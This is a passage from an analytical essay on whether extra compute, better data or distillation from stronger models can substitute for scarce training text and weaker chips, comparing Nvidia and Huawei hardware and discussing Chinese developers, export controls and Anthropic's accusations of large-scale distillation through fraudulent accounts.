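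The 5.17 figure is an extrapolation, because nobody can train infinitely many models. It comes from a curve fitted to four points, each of which is itself the estimated limit of another curve. The standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much data to match the best ensemble actually trained, which had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, and 2.09 times as much to match a single model of that size. These are still large savings, and they are measured against a recipe that already repeats its data.

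An ensemble of eight models takes eight times the compute to run, which would cancel the advantage of small models needing less compute in use. But Kim's team compressed most of the gain into one model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They had eight models of 300 million parameters generate text, mixed it with the original text, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, the new model 3.36, and the best ordinary model of that size 3.57. The new model therefore kept 83% of the benefit at an eighth of the size. Distilling a single 300-million-parameter model into another of the same size even produced a better model than the original, with a loss of about 3.43. All the original text came from the same 200 million tokens, so these improvements came from using more compute.

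Kim's team reports its largest saving in mathematics, a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed for a given performance. The team took Llama 3.2, a finished Meta model with 3 billion parameters, and trained it further on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on the full collection with an earlier study's settings averaged 39.2%. Much of the gain came from tuning, however. With the earlier settings, a model trained on 4 billion tokens scored 30.6%. Smaller batches (fewer examples per training step) and repeated passes over the data raised this to 35.8%, and combining eight models raised it to 40.6%. The model trained on all 73 billion tokens was not tuned in this way, so the 17.5-fold figure overstates how much data extra compute alone can replace.

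### The rising price in Q Labs' contest

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open contest on the same question. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. In the unlimited track, they may use up to 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a week. To convert a loss into an amount of data, the organisers compare it with the losses of Nanochat, a simple open-source language model, when trained on increasing amounts of text.

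In March 2026 Q Labs reported that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, had matched the Nanochat baseline trained on a billion tokens while using a tenth of the data. In April the record for unlimited computing fell to a loss of 3.001, equivalent to training on about 12 times as much data. In June Mandal and colleagues, most of them at Q Labs, reached 2.987, equivalent to 12.9 times as much.

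Their method produces many models from one training run. It repeatedly raises and then lowers the learning rate, saving a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. After a few cycles, each new copy also learns to imitate the previous one. A small set of text kept out of training then determines how much weight each copy gets in the average.

The paper gives losses for several amounts of training, so we can estimate how many additional tokens a model must process to replace each fresh token. The table uses the best result for each total number of passes across all models and converts losses with the Nanochat curve. The last column shows the additional tokens processed since the row above, divided by the additional fresh tokens they replaced.

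| Passes over 100 million tokens | Loss | Equivalent fresh tokens | Tokens processed per fresh token replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.765 | 0.25 billion | |
| 4 | 3.326 | 0.45 billion | 1.5 |
| 56 | 3.048 | 1.00 billion | 10 |
| 256 | 3.003 | 1.20 billion | 100 |
| 960 | 2.987 | 1.29 billion | 770 |

At first, the developer has to process 1.5 repeated tokens to get the benefit of one new token. By the end, it has to process 770, about 500 times as many.

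Part of the 12.9 comes from the contest's better model recipe. With it, a single pass matches 250 million tokens of Nanochat's training, as the first row shows. Repetition and averaging account for the remaining factor of about 5. That is close to Kim's 5.17 partly by luck, since Kim's baseline, unlike Nanochat's, repeats its data.

Measuring computing power in chip-hours gives a similar result. In late April, the record for runs limited to one hour on eight chips was 3.195, equivalent to having about 6 times as much data. The record for unlimited runs at the time was equivalent to double that multiple, but took about 275 times as many chip-hours.

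Better methods can reduce the compute needed to make up for limited data. A conventional ensemble of eight separately trained models needed 256 passes in total to reach the loss that Mandal's team reached in 56. In the one-hour track, entrants raised the data equivalent from about 4 times to 6 times in two months, while still limited to an hour on the same number of chips. So some of the gains that seem to come from replacing data with compute come from researchers finding better ways to use both.

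### The compute-data law

Qin and colleagues took a less optimistic view in July 2026, or at least their equation does when extended to large models. They asked how far extra compute can lower the loss of a model of a given size on a fixed body of text. Their law keeps the Chinchilla formula but replaces the number of tokens D with an effective number:

effective data = D + ηD′

D′ is the number of extra tokens the developer gets by repeating or rewriting the original ones. Token effectiveness, η (eta), is the value of an extra token compared with a fresh one, so it is 1 if the two are equally good and 0 if the extra token is useless. If r is D′/D, the number of extra passes, the law for η is

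η = (R*/r)(1 − e^(−r/R*))

For small r, η is close to 1. As r grows, the total benefit ηr approaches R*, so repetition can add at most R* times the value of the original data. If R* is 4, one extra pass is worth 88% as much as the same amount of fresh text, and nine extra passes are worth 40% as much on average. Even with unlimited passes, the data would be worth no more than five times its real size.

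The ceiling depends on the model and the data:

R* = K(D/N)^ρ N^σ

The fitted constants for repetition are ln K = 10.93, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, ln R* = 10.93 − 0.42 × ln 20 − 0.41 × ln 600,000,000 ≈ 1.38, so R* is about 4. The table below gives R* for larger models, calculated the same way.

| Model, at 20 tokens per parameter | R* | 2 passes | 4 passes | 10 passes | Unlimited passes |
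|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 4.0 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 7 billion | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 70 billion | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

*Effective data as a multiple of the original data.*

The last row uses Chinchilla's model size and amount of data. Two passes over that data have the same effect as one pass over nearly 1.5 times as much, and all further passes together add only another tenth.

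The fit only uses models of up to 600 million parameters, so the other two rows are extrapolations, the last by a factor of more than 100. The 95% interval for σ runs from −0.55 to −0.35. If we hold the estimate at 600 million parameters fixed and vary only σ, the ceiling at 70 billion is between 0.3 and 0.75. Qin's team also dropped the 15 runs that fitted worst, and keeping them would have made σ −0.63. When the team fitted the law to their two smallest model sizes and predicted the loss of the others, the predictions were typically off by about 8%. For comparison, 1.6 times the data would lower Chinchilla's total loss by less than 1%, based on the Chinchilla constants used earlier.

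Because ρ and σ are almost equal, model size nearly cancels out and R* depends almost entirely on the amount of data, falling by about 60% for every tenfold increase in tokens. The near-equality may be an accident of the fit, since the interval for ρ is also wide. But if it holds, developers can stretch a small amount of text proportionally much further than a large amount.

The law divides training into three regimes. Training is compute-bound if more passes over the same data would still lower the loss. It is data-bound once more passes stop helping and only new text would improve a model of that size. It is model-bound when even new text would not help and the developer needs a larger model. The compute-bound range shrinks as models and datasets grow.

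Qin's team also tested paraphrasing, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters to rewrite each document up to 16 times as questions, tables and other formats. At 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrasing worked better than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters but worse for those above 190 million. The fitted ceiling for paraphrasing is about 0.7 at 600 million parameters and close to zero at 7 billion.

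I put less weight on this result than on the one for repetition. It comes from a test of one small rewriting model, and Qin's team cites other studies in which rewritten text sped up pretraining by factors of 3 to 10. The team also did not count the compute needed to write the paraphrases. And because a rewriting model is trained on other text, its paraphrases may add information from outside the fixed supply, in which case some of the gain comes from extra data.

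### Why the studies differ

Scale explains much of the disagreement. Kim's team worked mainly with 200 million tokens and Q Labs with 100 million, while Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion. Qin's equation gives a ceiling of about 22 for Kim's 200 million tokens and a 600-million-parameter model, so it also implies that repetition is very valuable in a small experiment like Kim's.

Kim's team looked for a trend by repeating their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The saving stayed roughly constant, and they expect it to persist with more data. Over the same range, Qin's ceiling falls from 22 to about 9. Both results can be true because Qin's team compares repeated text with fresh text, while Kim's team compares a better way of using repeated text with a worse one. The better way could keep its advantage even as repetition itself loses value. But Chinchilla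 used nearly 900 times as much data as the largest of these experiments, and Q Labs calls the behaviour of its own techniques at larger scale an open question.

The two teams' tuning differs less than one might expect. Qin's team also adjusted weight decay, using values up to 1.6, and found that it should increase as data is repeated more. But they kept the batch size fixed, while Kim's team found that smaller batches helped.

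The two studies' methods differ most in averaging across models. Qin's equation describes a single model, and the team didn't test ensembles or distillation. In Kim's experiments, strong weight decay alone gave a 2.29-fold gain, and averaging more than doubled that. The ceiling of 0.6 is therefore an estimate for repetition in a single model, and a developer who trains many models may exceed it.

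If demand for text doubles each year and supply grows by 3%, the rates given at the start of this section, a fivefold saving in data would offset about two and a half years of growth in the gap between them. A 1.6-fold saving would offset about eight months.

### How many more chips a data shortage requires

The next table shows how much compute would make up for missing data in the Chinchilla case if the data can be repeated. We combine the corrected Chinchilla constants with Qin's equation for repetition, then choose the mix of a larger model and extra passes that reaches the same loss with the least compute.

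| Fresh data available | Compute needed without repetition | With repetition |
|---|---|---|
| All of Chinchilla's (1.4 trillion tokens) | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| A quarter | 3.7 times | 1.8 times |
| A tenth | No amount is enough | About 8 times |
| Less than about 4% | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

The 8 in the row for a tenth is a rough figure, because it assumes a model with more than a trillion parameters, over 2,000 times larger than any in Qin's experiments. The pattern is more reliable. The compute requirement still rises slowly at first and then steeply, but repeating data lowers the point below which no amount of compute is enough from about 190 billion tokens to about 60 billion.

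Scarce data makes chips matter more, because a developer with less data needs more compute to reach the same performance. Conversely, a developer with more data can manage with weaker chips. With twice as much data as a rival, it needs about a tenth less compute. With ten times as much, it needs nearly nine tenths less, if the extrapolation holds.

Scarce data doesn't make each additional chip more productive, though. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million tokens, repeating the data as many times as helped. Larger models, which need more chips, gained more from extra data. This agrees with Meta's earlier finding that data and parameters are complements.

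Xu's team tried another way to use extra compute on old text. At each step the model trains on both a passage and a copy with some of the words hidden, which doubles the amount of text it processes. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times the data.

The answer also changes when a developer can buy more data. Bryant and Liu calculated how best to divide a fixed budget between data and compute. In their example, data becomes 1,000 times more expensive relative to compute, as when a developer moves from web text to examples written by experts. The best plan then goes from about 3 passes over the data to 1,250 and buys about 140 times less data. Data's share of the budget still rises from 12% to 86%, so spending on compute falls by more than 80%, and the loss rises from 2.14 to 2.66. An input's share of spending typically rises with its price when other inputs are poor substitutes for it.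 Bryant and Liu chose the constants for overfitting as an illustration instead of measuring them, so the exact shares are only illustrative. But a developer on a fixed budget may well respond to expensive data by buying fewer chips, even though it uses each token far more often.

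## Can a developer with worse chips make up for them with data?

The calculations so far counted operations, regardless of which chips performed them. A developer with slower chips can make up for them directly by using more of them or running them for longer. Once there is enough data for the model, adding more of the same kind does not make up for slow chips. Better data reduces the compute a training run needs, but it closes a gap with rivals only if they don't have it too.

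### What makes a chip good

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it could perform each second if it never had to wait, but in practice it waits a lot. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which numbers move between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units, matters most for running a model, because the chip has to read the parameters repeatedly as it produces an answer. Training depends more on peak speed and on the links between chips, since thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step. Energy per operation limits how many chips a site can power and cool. Reliability matters because one failed machine can delay a whole training run.

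The table compares two chips from 2024, the B200 from the American company Nvidia and the Ascend 910C from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The link speeds come from Epoch AI, and the other specifications come from *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Energy per operation is the rated power divided by the peak speed.

| | Nvidia B200 | Huawei Ascend 910C | Nvidia's advantage |
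|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | 2,250 | 752 | 3.0 times |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 8.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 times |
| Links to other chips (terabytes per second, each way) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.3 times |
| Energy per operation (trillionths of a joule) | 0.44 | 0.93 | 2.1 times |

Software affects how much of a chip's peak speed a developer gets. Huawei's software for programming its chips came out twelve years after Nvidia's, and according to Blablová and Rahman, developers often complain that it crashes and is poorly documented.

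To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, usually by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei's 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100. The newer Ascend 950 counts as only about half, because it uses smaller pieces of silicon. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose this design to get fewer defective chips from China's less advanced factories. But the 950 has faster links than the 910C, and one version, the 950DT, also has more memory bandwidth, so no single number fully describes chip quality.

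### The arithmetic of slower chips

The compute a developer gets is the product of four things:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Chinchilla's training took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. Suppose a developer has 2,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of an H100, and achieves 40% of that. The run takes 5.9 × 10^23 / (2,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 737,500 seconds, or about 8.5 days. If the chips are a third as fast, the developer needs either nearly 26 days or 6,000 chips to finish in 8.5 days.

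In practice, the developer needs more than three times as many chips. If the larger cluster achieves only 30% of its peak speed instead of 40%, it needs 8,000 chips, four times as many as the cluster of 2,000 faster ones. Based on the energy figures in the table, the slower chips would then use about 2.8 times as much electricity. The larger cluster would also have more frequent failures. If each chip breaks down once in five years on average, a cluster of 2,000 has a failure every 22 hours and one of 8,000 has a failure every five and a half hours.

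Suppose the developer can't get more chips or more time, so it has only a third of Chinchilla's compute. However much data it has, the lowest reducible loss it can reach under the corrected Chinchilla constants is about 0.191, compared with Chinchilla's 0.157.

Better data works differently from more data. In the formula, tokens that are m times as valuable reduce the compute needed by a factor of m. If each token teaches the model as much as three ordinary ones, for example, a model with 73 billion parameters can match Chinchilla with about 450 billion tokens and a third of the compute. A developer whose chips are a third as fast therefore needs data three times as good to make up for them, which is a much harder requirement than having three times as much.

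The data also has to be exclusive. If a rival with fast chips gets the same data, the rival's compute needs fall by the same factor and the gap in chips matters as much as before. DeepSeek says it left the post-training algorithms of its V4.1 Flash model unchanged and made all the substantive changes in the data. The company automatically generated many practice tasks and had the model attempt them. Rivals can read that description, and those with better chips can generate more tasks and have their models attempt more of them.

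### Liang Wenfeng's fourfold gap

In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, roughly estimated that the best Chinese developers might need four times the compute to get the same results. He thought they might need twice the compute because their model structure and training methods were worse, and twice as much again because their lower data efficiency meant training on twice the data.

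Under the Chinchilla formula, better data can make up for worse chips. A developer that learns half as much from each token needs twice as many tokens to train the same model, which doubles the training compute, 6ND. Changing the model size can't avoid this doubling, because halving the value of every token has the same effect on the best achievable loss as halving the compute.

Multiplying the two gaps is right only if they are independent. If poor data causes part of the apparent gap in training methods, Liang's calculation counts that part twice and the true total is less than four. But the total could also be more than four, because the calculation assumes that the developer can find twice as much data. If the developer has only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, and each is half as useful, the model has to be about 2.4 times as large to reach the same loss. Training it then takes about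 2.4 times as much compute, which brings the total to about 4.9.

Slower chips multiply the effect of these gaps. A developer with a fourfold gap and chips a third as fast needs twelve times as many chips. Closing both of Liang's gaps would make up for chips a quarter as fast, but using data better would by itself make up only for chips half as fast. Liang said in the same interview that DeepSeek's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips, and had never been money.

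### How far numbers can replace quality

Even developers with the best chips have increased their compute more by adding chips than by using faster ones. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* gives Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth in training compute for leading models since 2018. The number of chips grew by a factor of 1.7 a year, the length of training runs by 1.5 and the speed of each chip by 1.4. Faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth, again on a logarithmic scale.

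Huawei's strategy is to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of its 910C chips, while Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, links 72 chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reports that each Huawei chip is a third as fast as Nvidia's, but with five times as many chips, the whole system is almost twice as fast. It also draws almost four times as much power, according to heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*, so each operation takes about twice the energy. China may have enough electricity for this, since it generated 2.4 times as much as the United States in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*.

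Links between chips become a problem in larger systems. Huawei designed its Atlas 950 to connect up to 8,192 chips, but they can't all communicate at full speed at once, unlike the chips in Nvidia's 72-chip rack. Messages between distant chips pass through shared connections, which may be congested. Such a system can work well if developers arrange the training so that neighbouring chips exchange the most data, but Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well it works.

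In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) estimates that a developer would need eight to ten Ascend 950DT chips to match the training output of one Nvidia GB300. The GB300 has about five times the raw speed of the Ascend chip, but communication delays and failures widen the gap in Cunningham's model.

Production is currently the tightest limit. To make up for its weaker chips, Huawei would need to produce more of them than Nvidia, but Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

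The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips placed next to the processor. Chinese firms are only beginning to make it in quantity, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign-made memory to run out this year. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as it got domestically in 2028, its output would reach only about 11%.

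The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that Huawei would still produce less than half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. Epoch AI's figures support this only for chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. If we count every chip Huawei makes in 2026, it would need to increase production 26-fold to match Nvidia's output that year, which is still far more than it can achieve by 2027.

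### The Horinger data centre

A developer also has to bring its chips together. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then uses Huawei's sales to infer which chips it probably contains. The resulting estimate is about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

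That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so the share could be from about 3% to 12% even if the figure for Colossus is exact. According to Epoch AI, the largest site in August 2024 had 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the record has doubled every seven months since. Horinger has almost the same capacity today as that 2024 site, so by this measure it is a little over two years behind. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

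Horinger may not remain among China's largest sites. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* cites a Bloomberg report that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished and partly switched on a site that uses only Chinese chips. A gigawatt is about six times the power Horinger's computing equipment now uses.

### Training on Chinese chips and running on them

News reports often say that a Chinese model "uses" Chinese chips without saying for what. Training a model from scratch is the harder test.

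| Model | Role of Chinese chips |
|---|---|
| Spark 3.5 (iFlytek, January 2024) | Reportedly did all the training, a first for a language model |
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei) | About 6,000 Ascend chips did the training, at 30% of peak speed |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan, 2026) | More than 50,000 chips did the training |
| R2 (DeepSeek) | DeepSeek tried to train it on Ascend chips, failed and went back to Nvidia |
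| V4 (DeepSeek, April 2026) | Run the model, and reportedly did some of the training, at an unknown stage |
| V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek, 2026) | Run the model for large numbers of users |
| GLM (Z.ai) | Will train future versions at the new site, according to Bloomberg's source |

These training runs are still exceptions. Blablová and Rahman counted 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western chips. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

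LongCat is the best evidence that Chinese chips can handle a very large run. The model, built by the delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion per token. With 35 trillion training tokens, the 6ND rule gives about 1.0 × 10^25 operations, 17 times as many as Chinchilla. Using all the parameters for every token would have taken 33 times as much compute. Cunningham infers from Meituan's comments about memory that the chips were probably similar to the 910B, and estimates that the run took about 33 days.

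The 910B's peak speed is 376 trillion operations per second, so by the identity above, 50,000 chips would have had to average about 19% of that speed over those 33 days, including time lost to failures. That is plausible, but Meituan hasn't published the actual duration or the share of peak speed it reached. The finished model performs about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, and worse than the leading ones. LongCat needed fewer chips for training mostly because its design left 97% of the parameters unused at any moment, not because of its huge dataset.

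Running a model on Huawei's chips is easier than training one, and DeepSeek has published figures from real use. On December 1, 2026, it released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). It also compared the Ascend 950DT with an unnamed rival chip at a busy time of day. At the same customer prices, each 950DT brought in the equivalent of 118 yuan an hour and each rival chip 318, according to HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*. People in the industry think the rival is Nvidia's B200 or GB200.

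So DeepSeek needs about 2.7 Ascend chips to do the work of one rival chip, far fewer than the eight to ten that Cunningham estimates it takes to match a GB300 in training. Price narrows the gap further, since Epoch AI assumes an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. If the rival chip costs about as much as a B300, a dollar spent on Ascend chips earns about a quarter less than a dollar spent on the rival chip, before electricity and other costs.

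More data can also help make up for weak chips here, through the overtraining described earlier. The 23-billion-parameter model that matched Chinchilla needs a third as many operations as Chinchilla for each token it generates, so the same number of chips, each a third as fast, could serve the same users. Since the smaller model takes more compute to train, a developer with both kinds of chips would want to train it on the better ones and run it on the weaker ones. ByteDance and Tencent were planning to do this in 2025, according to Blablová and Rahman.

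### What export controls show about chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, so China is the best real-world test of what developers can do with fewer and worse chips. Some people think better engineering has largely made up for the restrictions. In 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had mostly overcome the restrictions and that Chinese models rivalled American ones, as Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has asked why China can't just put four or ten times as many chips together, given its cheap energy.

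ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China makes far fewer suitable chips. Huang's claim that China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips seems to include chips that control cars and washing machines. Chinese companies also compete with one another for the available chips, and they would have to concentrate them more than any American company does.

The better evidence for Huang's side is how well Chinese models perform. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* summarises a study by the Institute for Progress, a research organisation in Washington. The study estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. Training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year, according to Heffernan, so a 16-fold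 lead would put China about 21 months behind if nothing else mattered. A lag of six and a half months corresponds to a lead of only 2.4 times. Something other than compute seems to have made up for the remaining factor of nearly seven.

That is a large effect, but the estimate is rough, because a country does not put all its computing power into its best model. Better data is also only one possible explanation. The institute stresses distillation from stronger models, and DeepSeek's published advances are largely in model design. For example, V4.1 Flash needs only about a quarter as much memory for each token of a conversation as V4 Flash did.

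Most of the models that kept up were trained on Nvidia chips, so the short lag doesn't show that Chinese chips are good enough. The institute expects American-designed chips to provide about 65% of China's computing power in 2027, partly through foreign cloud services. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

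The companies that have become most efficient still want more chips. An efficient developer can match last year's model with fewer chips, but it can use the ones it saves to train a better model. In July 2026, two years after describing the fourfold gap, Liang told investors that computing resources were China's biggest gap with the United States, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*.

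## Can data taken from a stronger model replace chips and researchers?

A developer that trains its model on a stronger model's answers can probably get close to that model's performance with several times less compute. This is the strongest case for data as a substitute, because the developer benefits from chips and research that someone else has paid for. But training on these answers is much more useful for catching up with the leader than for overtaking it.

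### How distillation works

In distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the weaker one is the student. DeepSeek's team describes the process in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on a model that reasons at length before it answers:

1. The team collected questions, most of them in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.
2. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several answers to each question, including all its reasoning.
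3. The team threw out wrong answers and reasoning that was hard to read, for example because it mixed languages.
4. Each student learned to predict the remaining answers token by token, just as a model learns from ordinary text.

This produced about 600,000 examples of reasoning, and the team added about 200,000 on other tasks, such as writing and translation. The whole set has about 4.3 billion tokens (804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each), compared with the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek had used to pretrain the model behind R1. The students were existing open models from Alibaba and Meta, trained on two or three passes through the set.

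These steps take very little compute. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so writing 4.3 billion tokens takes about 3.2 × 10^20 operations, not counting the discarded answers. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on those tokens three times takes about 2.5 × 10^21 operations. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's own training at 4 × 10^24 operations, 1,600 times the compute for training the student.

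The stronger model's answers also carry the results of research. DeepSeek's team first tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models, which failed to improve, and then tried two other methods that didn't work. A developer that has the finished answers can skip these failed experiments.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. The compute or tokens spent on distillation must also stay below a threshold that depends on the student's size. Distillation therefore suits developers who have little compute but can use a rival's model.

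### The DeepSeek-R1 students

AIME and MATH in the table below are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
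| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but little of it on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. Apparently a small model can learn the steps for solving school mathematics problems but can store fewer scientific facts. The two smallest students also started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, which probably widened the difference.

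The 32-billion-parameter student needs only 14% less compute per token than R1, and Alibaba had already pretrained it. Its scores therefore show that a developer with a good model can add R1's reasoning to it with little extra compute, but not that one could build such a model from scratch with a small fraction of R1's compute.

DeepSeek's team also compared distillation with reinforcement learning alone. They trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for over 10,000 steps without using any of R1's answers. It scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, well below the distilled version's 72.6% and 62.1%. For a model of this size, training on a few billion tokens from a stronger model improved performance more than a large amount of additional compute did.

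According to the paper, DeepSeek trained these students only on the teacher's finished answers, so a rival could do the same with any model whose answers and reasoning it can obtain. Epoch AI thought the students had learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which outside users normally can't see.

### Closing a tenfold gap in compute

Epoch AI asked whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can keep up. Gaps this large do exist. In 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined. As with better data, an improvement narrows such a gap only if it helps the smaller developer more.

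One way to catch up is to invent better methods faster. A developer with few chips has good reason to look for methods that need fewer of them, and can take more risks because it loses less when a run fails. But testing ideas takes compute, and AI companies use most of theirs for experiments. The richest companies can also outbid others for talent. Junior researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Some inventions also save a larger share of the compute in larger training runs. Epoch AI notes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute.

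Developers can also copy published methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The team used about half the compute, but its program scored 80% on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Similarly, several developers had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But working out the details and training a model takes time, and the leader keeps improving its own models meanwhile. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need for research. Leaders can also copy their followers, especially those that publish their models.

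Distillation favours the follower more clearly, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that it reduces the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The savings can be much larger for a narrow skill. On MATH, models distilled from R1 matched others trained with orders of magnitude more pretraining compute, while on GPQA the saving was only several-fold.

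The evidence for broad skills is weaker. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the tokens. Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper limit on the effect of distillation, because distillation was only part of the training process. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini may have several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time in blind comparisons. However, GPT-5-mini does worse on some other tests.

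The Olmo figure also leaves out the chip time used to produce the data. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the model, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the team used millions of chip-hours on borrowed machines to generate text for it. Developers that buy answers from a rival's service use the rival's chips for that work. Lambert therefore calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute".

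If distillation cut the compute a follower needs by a factor of four, a tenfold compute gap would shrink to 2.5-fold. If training compute for leading models grows fivefold a year, as Heffernan estimated, the follower would then be about seven months behind instead of 17.

### The dispute over Chinese models

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. The table converts the number of exchanges into tokens, using Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

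| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens | Main skills targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Coding, use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Coding, use of tools |

Lambert thinks the amounts of data Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve a model, since Olmo 3 used only about 20 billion tokens at the same stage of training. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible. But that share may have nearly as many tokens as the 4.3 billion DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1, though only about a fifth as many examples. So the volume alone doesn't show how much DeepSeek gained. Anthropic could see what the companies asked for, but not how much the answers improved their models.

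Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on American models. It also says that distilling at this scale takes advanced chips, so restricting chip sales limits distillation too. Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported the restrictions, but it is right about chips, because a developer needs them to train on hundreds of billions of tokens.

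On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list of accused companies. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies also said DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of distilled data.

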